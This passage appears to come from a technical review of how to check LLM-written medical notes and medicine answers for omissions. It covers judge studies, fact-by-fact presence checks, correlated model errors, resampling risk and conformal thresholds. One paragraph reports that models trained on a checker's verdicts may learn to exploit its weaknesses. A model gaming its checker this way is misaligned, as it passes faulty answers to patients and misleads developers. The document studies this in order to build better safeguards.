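| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
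| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

As expected, the judges told to check only support missed omissions, since they weren't instructed to look for them. Even asking judges to check for completeness helped little. Those that answered yes or no flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the clean ones. Those that gave scores flagged both kinds of note at nearly the same low rate.

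*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites two other studies from 2026 with similar findings. In one, models reviewing answer keys caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. In the other, judges did little better than chance at telling whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. The study of mental health chatbots described earlier, *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, reports the opposite pattern, though it used a different task and a measure that depends on how common each fault is.

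### Better wording, more votes and prompt search

Most developers would respond to these results by adjusting the judge, and the table includes three such adjustments. Averaged over the designs, asking for completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052, using a score instead of a yes-or-no answer raised it by 0.053, and combining eight verdicts raised it by 0.036.

The team also edited the production judge mentioned earlier, whose instructions exclude omissions. Deleting that exclusion lowered the share of notes with omissions that it flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of clean notes, so the added instruction was the only wording change that caught more omissions without more false alarms. But that version still flagged notes with omissions only about twice as often as clean ones.

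Finally, they ran GEPA, a program that has a model read about a judge's mistakes and rewrite the judge's prompt, then keeps the rewrites that score better. The main search targeted the best of the eight judges and a checker that examined one fact at a time. Both winning prompts scored better during the search, but on 47 consultations the team had set aside, one changed paired discrimination by +0.004 and the other by −0.023.

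A prompt from an earlier search also did poorly on new notes, with 23.0% detection and 21.9% false alarms. It instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. But the judges ran without reasoning and had to answer within 1,024 tokens, which left little room to do that.

### List the facts, then check each one

A *presence check* replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with a closed question about one specific item. Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. A judge asked "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" only has to look for it, whereas a judge asked whether the note is complete has to recall the allergy from a long transcript.

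The team built a pipeline around this idea:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript. It never sees the note.
2. An audit removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 facts remain per note.
3. A judge decides for each fact whether the note states it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The pipeline takes a second look at the facts that the judge called absent.
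5. It flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

They also reused the prompt from the earlier search and let the judge reason. This *evolved prompt* follows a similar procedure within one call and returns a score from 0 to 10. The team ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below 10.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | What a flag contains |
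|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the transcript |
| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

For critical facts alone, the pipeline caught 39.7% of omissions and the evolved prompt caught 58.9%. Both are large improvements, but the evolved prompt still missed about four in ten. The pipeline cost about 45 cents a note and the evolved prompt about 5 cents a call. The pipeline's flags may be worth the price for a system that repairs its own drafts, because a program can act on "the note lacks the clindamycin allergy" but not on a score of 9.

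Detection also depends on how the pipeline combines its verdicts. One method is to calculate the share of listed facts that the note contains, but one missing fact in 38 barely changes that share. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929. On the 47 consultations set aside, with false alarms at 2.1%, a threshold on this share caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. Flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts. Extending this rule to supporting facts raised too many false alarms. On the full set, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean ones, because a good note leaves out many minor facts.

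One experiment separated the effect of having a list from the effect of checking each item. An ordinary judge had a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. When the judge received the pipeline's list of facts but still gave one score for the whole note, discrimination rose to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list, reached 0.786. The list therefore accounted for roughly a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest, although the 0.634 figure comes from a single run.

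More reasoning explains only part of the gain. The same ordinary judge rose from 0.570 to 0.670 with a large reasoning budget and no list, and reached 0.699 with both.

Presence checks don't replace checks for distortion. The share of facts the pipeline found present had a paired discrimination of only 0.661 on added or altered facts, lower than that of any of the eight judges.

### When the fact survives elsewhere

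Suppose a consultation note should record a penicillin allergy under "Allergies". That section is blank, but the plan reads "Avoid penicillin because of previous reaction." A presence check on the whole note finds the allergy and passes the note.

In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, the main statement of a fact was missing but another full statement of it remained. The pipeline flagged none of these notes. The evolved prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same rate as for clean notes. Letting ordinary judges reason at greater length didn't help with these cases either.

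Whether such a note is faulty is debatable. Someone who reads all of it will find the fact, but a nurse who checks only the allergies section won't. In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the full set, the remaining statement was under a different heading.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* proposes checking each section separately but doesn't test this. Whoever writes a content requirement can name the section where the content must appear, as in "The allergies section states that the patient is allergic to penicillin." A program can then give the judge only that section.

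### How far to trust the judge study

The main judges all came from one model family, and the eight designs ran without reasoning. When the team repeated two designs with a Gemini model, the one that scored completeness flagged 19.1% to 20.5% of notes with omissions and 0.9% to 3.6% of clean ones. That is usable, unlike the results from the original eight. Reasoning can't be switched off for that model, so it isn't clear whether the model family or the reasoning made the difference. Paired discrimination was still much lower on omissions (at most 0.683) than on added or altered facts (above 0.95). A newer judge may therefore be useful on single notes, but it needs separate testing on omissions.

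The study's lead author, a physician, validated the results. He read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But ten selected disagreements are a small sample, he had designed the methods he was grading, and he works at Composo, which has a commercial interest in better checkers. The team released the note pairs, prompts and verdicts, so others can repeat the work.

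The pipeline may also have an unfair advantage because it finds omissions in much the same way the team created them. However, a cruder method with its own prompts and list of facts scored 0.801 on the same pairs, compared with the pipeline's 0.786. Still, no outside clinician has labelled the omissions, and the team chose the flagging rules for both successful methods after seeing some results.

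### What happened on notes from real products

In *One note in three*, the same team (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran three commercial note-writing products on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, producing 565 notes. A model ran twelve searches and proposed 13,678 possible errors. A filter for importance reduced these to 5,898. Two models from different families then tried to refute them, and a third settled disagreements, leaving 618 verified findings.

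At least one verified failure appeared in 31.3% of the notes. The failures were concentrated in allergy and medication information, invented patient identities, and physical examinations recorded for telephone calls. An independent clinician judged 12 of the findings without knowing their status and upheld all of them.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. Fox and colleagues attribute much of such variation to the standard reviewers apply. When they changed one model's instruction from strict to lenient and kept everything else the same, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample contained a failure, depending on the standard.

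*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* then tested its methods on 261 of these notes. In 87 of them the census had verified an omission, and in the other 174 it had found no fault. With the thresholds from the constructed notes, both methods raised far more flags:

| Method | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no finding flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 29.9% | 9.8% |
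| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Some of the flags in the last column are probably correct, because the census used a strict standard and real notes leave out more than one fact. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts absent per note here, compared with 1.1 in the constructed set. After the team lowered its threshold to suit the new notes, the evolved prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. A developer therefore has to set the threshold using the system's own texts rather than copy one from a benchmark.

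The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes that had a verified omission. In 34 of those 45, a comparison of wording suggested that the pipeline had found the same missing fact as the census. It flagged the other 11 for something else, so the program would have repaired a different gap.

### OmitEHR: learning what belongs in a summary

A hospital record contains far too many facts to check them all, so a semantic check needs a way to decide which ones matter. *MED-OMIT*, first published in 2023, was an early attempt. According to *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), it extracts individual facts from a conversation between doctor and patient, uses an LLM judge to find those missing from the note, and weights each missing fact by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. This is sensible for symptoms, but it could give little weight to a required fact that doesn't affect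 the diagnosis, such as an allergy.

Lin and colleagues instead learn what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. They took 5,000 hospital admissions, with 2.9 million sentences, and had a model label whether the clinician's summary reflected each sentence. They trained a smaller model to predict these labels. For a new admission, OmitEHR works as follows:

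1. The trained model ranks every sentence in the record by how likely a clinician would be to include its content.
2. The program keeps the top 100.
3. A language model checks whether the new summary covers each of them.
4. The program reports those that the summary doesn't cover.

This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary, depending on the language model. The cost of the coverage checks doesn't grow with the length of the record, because there are never more than 100 of these checks.

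Two clinicians reviewed the ten candidates that a learned ranking placed highest for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them considered 141 of the 250 candidates (56.4%) to be clinically meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 71 (28.4%). When a language model ranked the sentences instead, those counts fell to 83 and 17, so the learned ranking was clearly better on these summaries. The clinicians' low agreement also shows how uncertain it is what a summary should contain.

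The review measured how many of the reported omissions were real, but not how many real omissions OmitEHR missed. It probably missed many, because the top 100 contained on average only 52% of the sentences whose content the clinicians' summaries reflected, at least indirectly. Much of this shortfall is due to the list's length, since a typical admission had about 580 sentences and more than a third of all sentences counted as relevant. OmitEHR doesn't check whether a summary includes a fact that isn't on the list, so even a perfectly reliable presence check would miss that omission.

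Old summaries are also a poor source for requirements that clinicians often neglected. If clinicians left allergies out of many summaries because the record listed them elsewhere, a model trained on those summaries will learn to rank allergies low.

### What human reviewers catch

An alternative is to have a person read every text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* includes several human comparisons from other studies but none of its own. In one from 2025, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which researchers had planted errors. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

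Reviewers did better on other tasks. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, where readers can often tell from the sentence itself that a word is missing.

These figures come from different texts and different kinds of omission, so they don't establish whether people or the two successful methods do better on clinical notes. They do suggest that human reviewers, unlike ordinary LLM judges, are not especially weak at catching omissions. They also suggest that relying on an unaided reader as the last safeguard is risky. Asking a pharmacist who has to approve each answer "Does this tell the patient to take it once a week?" would help more than asking them to look it over.

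### A fixed list or an extracted list

The weekly methotrexate statement is fixed in advance, so it doesn't need to be extracted. An ordinary judge would have to identify that fact without being given it, but the checker already has it and can test directly whether the answer states it. A developer with six required statements should run six such checks and act on each verdict, rather than request a single completeness score.

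The judge study supports this design but doesn't give its detection rate. The pipeline missed 91 of 151 critical omissions, and each miss could have happened because the list lacked the fact, the audit graded it too low, or the judge accepted something that remained in the note. In 22 of these cases, the note still contained the full fact elsewhere. A fixed list removes extraction and grading errors, so a checker for the weekly statement should do better than the pipeline's 39.7%. How much better depends on the judge and on how the assistant phrases its answers.

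A model first has to find the patient's penicillin allergy in the transcript, and the evidence on how well models do this is mixed. In a test on scripted consultations, the method that built the benchmark's lists recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same conversations. This excludes three of the 30 lists, which had failed their audit. Recordings of spoken consultations were harder. With the first version of the extraction prompt, a third of the lists from one collection still had material faults after a round of correction, partly because the model had turned garbled speech into definite facts. Later versions of the prompt reduced that share to 7%.

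Models are even less reliable at deciding which facts matter. When two leading models graded the same details by importance without guidance, their agreement was 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. With written criteria, two models from different families reached 0.662. Such criteria are a kind of fixed list, since they specify in advance what counts as critical.

The same idea can make extraction easier by replacing an open search for everything important with one narrow question. The program can have the model answer a fixed question about the transcript, "Does the patient report an allergy, and to what?", and then check the note for each answer. This still fails if the patient says only that "those white tablets brought me out in a rash" and the model doesn't connect this with an allergy.

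If the patient's medical record has an allergy field, the program can read the entry from there without a model. It should still check the transcript for allergies, because the record won't yet contain one that the patient mentions for the first time today.

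## How much does a checker reduce the risk of releasing a bad text?

Even a checker that misses some faults can make an assistant much safer. The remaining risk depends on how often the model writes a faulty draft and what share of them the checker catches, and it rises if the system keeps redrafting until a draft passes.

### The faults that remain

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a medicines assistant writes 100,000 answers that should tell the patient to take methotrexate weekly, and 2% of them omit this instruction. The checker has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

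| | Checker flags the answer | Checker passes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement missing | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Statement present | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |

The checker reduces undetected faults from 2% of all answers to 0.2%. But only 1,800 of its 4,740 flags (38%) are correct, because there are so many good answers that the 3% it flags by mistake outnumber the 90% of bad answers it catches.

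If *p* is the share of drafts that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

- the share of all drafts that are faulty and missed is *p*(1 − *d*);
- the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Halving *p*, for instance with a better prompt, therefore reduces the missed faults as much as halving the checker's miss rate does.

Developers often measure *d* on errors that they planted themselves. Suppose the checker catches 90% of those but only 50% of the errors the model really makes. It then misses 1,000 faulty answers, or 1% of all answers, which is five times as many as the developer expects. It also raises 3,940 flags instead of the expected 4,740, which the developer could easily mistake for a sign that the model has improved.

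Detection could be lower on real errors because planted ones are often more clear-cut. A developer deletes the whole weekly sentence, whereas a model may include only part of its content, such as "7.5 mg a week". Detection can also be higher on real texts, as it was on the commercial notes in the judge study, though false alarms rose there too.

### Regenerating until a draft passes

Suppose the system discards every flagged draft and asks the model for another until one passes. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to be faulty, the share of released texts that are faulty is

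*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

When *p* is 2%, 0.21% of released texts are faulty. For a question on which the model fails 80% of the time, the checker still catches 90% of faulty drafts, but 8% of all drafts are faulty and pass, while 19.4% are correct and pass. About 29% of the released texts are therefore faulty (8 ÷ 27.4).

This share stays the same however many attempts the system allows. A higher limit means that more patients get a model's text, good or bad, instead of the fallback:

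| Maximum attempts | Faulty text released | Correct text released | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 19.4% | 72.6% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 43.7% | 38.3% |
| 10 | 28.0% | 67.9% | 4.1% |
| No limit | 29.2% | 70.8% | 0% |

There can be such questions even when the average fault rate is only 2%. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 questions are hard, and the model omits the statement in 1,600 of those answers and in 400 of the other 98,000. If the system sends the fallback after the first flag, it releases 200 faulty answers, as before. If it keeps redrafting until the checker passes a draft, it releases about 625, nearly all of them on hard questions.

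Real attempts aren't fully independent. If the checker's complaint includes the approved sentence, the next draft should be better, but a model that lacks a fact will probably omit it again. The basic problem still remains, and researchers have measured it in programming.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had language models write programs until one passed a short set of tests. They then ran a much longer set to find faulty programs that had passed the short one. Weaker models produced such programs more often. Even with unlimited tries, some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

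They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each faulty one that passed a penalty between 0 and 8. When the penalty was above 0, the best limit was often fewer than 10 attempts, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. This is because problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a draft that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. The models are now old, but the argument applies to any checker that accepts some faulty outputs.

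By the same calculation, if the fallback counts as zero, releasing model text on the hard methotrexate questions is worthwhile only if a faulty answer does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good (70.8 ÷ 29.2). An answer that leads a patient to take methotrexate daily does far more harm than that, so the system should send the pharmacist's text.

### Choosing texts because they pass

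The checker in the first example misses a tenth of the faulty answers, and only those can reach patients. If the developer uses the same checker to measure the quality of released answers, it will find few or no faults among them. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would not have seen the gap in their own experiment if they had used the short set of tests both to select programs and to evaluate them.

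Picking the best of several drafts has a similar effect. Suppose the model writes ten drafts and the system releases the one with the highest score. A draft can score highly because it is good or because the checker scored it wrongly. Adding more drafts makes it more likely that a faulty one will get a very high score.

Training on the checker's verdicts can teach the model the checker's mistakes. If the developer trained the model on passing drafts for the hard questions, 29% of those drafts would lack the weekly statement. If the developer instead rewarded the model for passing, training would reinforce any wording that passes, including wording that the checker wrongly accepts as the required statement. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses instead of doing the task.

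Once a developer has trained the model with the checker, the old detection rate no longer applies, because the model makes fewer of the errors the checker catches while its other errors persist or become more common. To measure the new rate, the developer needs a separate set of human-labelled answers that isn't used to select drafts or train the model.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Adding a second checker can reduce misses. If each checker misses 10% of faulty answers and their misses are independent, only 1% of faulty answers, or 20 of the 2,000, get past both. Supporters of N-version software, in which several programs do the same job and vote, also assumed that faults in the different programs were independent.

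Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases.

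Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

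The result comes from one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It shows that several versions together may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of N-version software criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately.

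### Language models share errors too

Language models have more in common than those students did, since many learn from similar texts by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

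More accurate models make fewer errors but tend to share more of them. Kim and colleagues found this even among models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found it among recent models used as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers about 92% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

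Such correlations make a vote less informative than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify pairs of sentences by entailment, the same kind of judgement a checker makes about a required statement. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.2. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases.

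People disagree about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, and the study counted whatever most of 100 people chose as correct, so some of the "errors" are debatable. The judges should agree with people more often about a clear statement on weekly dosing. But a second opinion would be most useful for ambiguous answers, where the study suggests that a second model often repeats the first one's mistake.

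How much models' errors overlap depends on the task and the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on difficult questions and found that their agreement on wrong answers ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. Developers therefore have to measure the overlap for their particular checkers and faults.

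The writer and the checker can also share errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models. A medicines checker that relies on its own knowledge could accept a wrong dosing schedule for the same reason. Giving the checker the approved statement removes much of this risk.

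### A second prompt, a second model or a checker of another kind

Asking the same model again with a different prompt is easy, but how much it helps is unpredictable. Hossain and colleagues gave five small models two kinds of prompt each. On one dataset, a model's answers to the two prompts shared somewhat fewer errors than different models' answers did. On another, they shared considerably more, with a difference in correlation of 0.19.

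Choosing a model from another company doesn't make its errors independent either. The error correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, it was only 0.07, partly because the small models made many errors of their own. Adding the five small models to six leading ones made the panel's errors more independent. But on one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three best models alone reached 93.3%.

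A second model can still be worthwhile if either checker can block an answer. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of faulty answers and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.40 when three small models judged short factual claims with an altered number. If *m* is 10%, two checkers with this correlation would both miss 4.6% of faulty answers, or 92 of the 2,000. That is more than four times the number expected if the checkers were independent, but less than half of the 200 that one checker misses. Two checkers also raise more false alarms than one, up to 6% if each flags 3% of correct answers and they never flag the same one.

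Zhou and Lin also gave the same three models a trusted reference for each claim, which changed the task from recalling a fact to comparing two texts:

| How the panel decides | Claims with a changed number accepted | Correct claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, no reference | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| All three must accept, no reference | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| Majority, with the reference | 0% | 100% |

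Requiring all three models to agree halved the number of false claims accepted, but it also halved the number of true claims accepted. The reference removed both kinds of error. This is close to the best possible case, because a single number in the claim contradicted the reference. On a set of scientific claims, with references from a simple search program, the panel accepted about 2% of the false claims instead of 21%, but only about 30% of the true ones instead of 60%.

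References made the panel worse at catching claims that contradicted themselves. It accepted 42 of 300 such claims (14%) with a reference and only about 1% without one. Comparing a claim with the reference seems to have drawn attention away from the contradiction inside the claim. For a methotrexate answer, this is a reason to check separately for the weekly statement and for sentences that conflict with it.

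A checker that uses a different method should fail on different texts. An exact comparison can confirm that the approved sentence is present without interpreting it, while an LLM judge looks for contradictions in the rest of the answer. The two check different things, and either can block the answer. They can still fail together if both receive a wrong diagnosis, a wrong prescription record or an outdated requirement. Zhou and Lin's results come from one-sentence claims and small models, so they don't give a miss rate for long answers about medicines.

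### What a test without misses establishes

Suppose the developer tests the checker on *n* independent faulty answers and it catches all of them. If its true miss rate is *m*, the probability of this is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a checker misses none of *n* faulty answers in a test, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 3/*n*. For 300 faulty answers, that limit is about 1%, which matches the IEC catalogue's figure of 300 failure-free runs. If 2% of drafts are faulty, then at most about 0.02% of all drafts would be faulty and get past the checker. One miss in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 answers.

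At a fault rate of 2%, experts would have to label about 15,000 answers to find 300 real faults. They could also read a random sample of released answers. If a sample of 3,000 contains no faults, the share of faulty answers among all released answers is below about 0.1%. This estimate covers errors by the trigger, the checker and the repair step together, provided the sample includes answers for which the trigger never fired.

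The trials must be independent and resemble real use. Ten rewordings of each of 30 faulty answers are not 300 independent trials, because a checker that misses one may miss all ten. A developer who fixes the checker after a miss needs a new test set. Replacing the experts with an LLM judge also saves only a limited amount of human labeling. Kohli cites a 2025 proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

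For very small risks, the bound becomes impractical. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a billion trials would take three billion trials without a failure, or about 95 years at one per second. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also rejected testing several versions separately and multiplying their failure rates, because no feasible experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

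### Thresholds with a guaranteed average error rate

Many checkers return a score, so the developer has to choose the threshold below which an answer fails. *Conformal risk control* is a method for choosing it so that one kind of error stays below a target on average. Suppose a higher score means a safer answer and the developer wants to miss at most 5% of faulty ones:

1. Experts collect *n* past answers that are known to be faulty.
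2. The checker scores each of them.
3. The developer chooses the lowest threshold for which (missed answers + 1) / (*n* + 1) is at most 0.05.

With a sample of 99 faulty answers, the threshold can miss up to four and still meet the target. With 19, it can't miss any. With fewer than 19, no threshold based on the scores can meet the target, so the system would have to flag every answer. The added 1 accounts for the chance that the next faulty answer scores higher than all those in the sample.

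The guarantee holds on average over the samples the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still give a bad threshold. A stricter version limits the miss rate with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, it requires at least 59 faulty answers instead of 19, by the calculation for tests without misses.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this approach, called CRC Monitor, on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. A separate model scored the text after each step, and the monitor raised an alarm when the score fell below the threshold. In the main experiments they set a limit on false alarms, and false alarms stayed within that limit on average.

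Limiting false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches much. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the research, the monitor caught about 80% of wrong solutions by a weak model and 75% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5 when false alarms were limited to 20%. On one set of harmful conversations it caught only 32%, because the scoring model was less suited to them. A required warning needs a limit on misses instead, which Schirmer and colleagues also tested. The monitor kept to this limit too, but strict limits caused many false alarms.

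All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble past ones. A new version of the model, a revised drug label or a different group of patients can invalidate them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another whose error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 transfers, the released outputs exceeded the permitted error rate. A guarantee can also hold on average but fail for a particular group. If 5% of faulty answers are in Spanish and the checker misses all of those but no others, it still meets a 5% target for missed faulty answers.

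Kotte's target is the share of released outputs that are faulty, not the share of faulty outputs that the checker misses. If a share μ of drafts is faulty and at most a share α of released texts may be, the system has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its drafts, however good the checker is. For the hard questions, with μ at 80% and α at 1%, this is about 80%. No threshold can make that model useful on those questions, so the developer needs a better model, inserted text or a fallback.

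Theoretical results on semantic filtering show that no program can correctly judge the meaning of every possible text, but they don't measure how often a checker will miss one known statement in a particular assistant's answers.

### Time, money and reviewers' attention

Checks run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, but each new draft adds writing and checking time. With a 2% fault rate and no limit on attempts, the system needs an average of 1.05 drafts per question, and 3.6 on the hard questions. If a draft takes 2 to 20 seconds, as Pitis and colleagues estimate for a turn, a patient with a hard question waits an average of 7 to 73 seconds, not counting the checks.

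He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested a panel of models that approves or rejects commands for cloud computing systems. The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, with longer delays for riskier commands. It approved 0.3% of unsafe commands, while a single model approved 18.5%. The panel's models had different roles and some could veto a command, so those features may explain more of the improvement than the number of models does. He and Yu built the system themselves and left ambiguous cases out of these results.

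A signal that takes less compute usually catches less. Schirmer and colleagues tried replacing the separate scoring model with the writing model's own token probabilities, which took almost no extra compute to obtain. With false alarms limited to about 30%, detection on the weak model's solutions fell from over 90% to around 50%. In Zhou and Lin's experiments, the calls to judge models cost about a thousandth of a cent per claim, and finding trusted references was the main expense. For a fixed statement such as weekly dosing, a pharmacist writes the reference once.

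Human review is much more expensive. If a pharmacist spends two minutes on each of the 4,740 flags in the first example, the work takes 158 hours, 98 of them on false alarms. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with most flagged answers may also start to approve them too quickly. He and Yu mention this problem but didn't measure it. If the pharmacist wrongly approves 10% of the 1,800 faulty answers that the checker caught, 180 more reach patients, in addition to the 200 that the checker missed.

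The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a stricter setting catches 95% of the faulty answers but flags 10% of the correct ones. It misses 100 faulty answers instead of 200 and raises 9,800 false alarms instead of 2,940. If a flag only makes the program insert the approved sentence, most false alarms just give a patient the same instruction twice, and the stricter setting is probably better. If a pharmacist reviews every flag, the 6,960 extra flags (6,860 false alarms and 100 faults) take 232 hours, and the pharmacist may well miss more faults than the 100 additional ones that the stricter setting catches.
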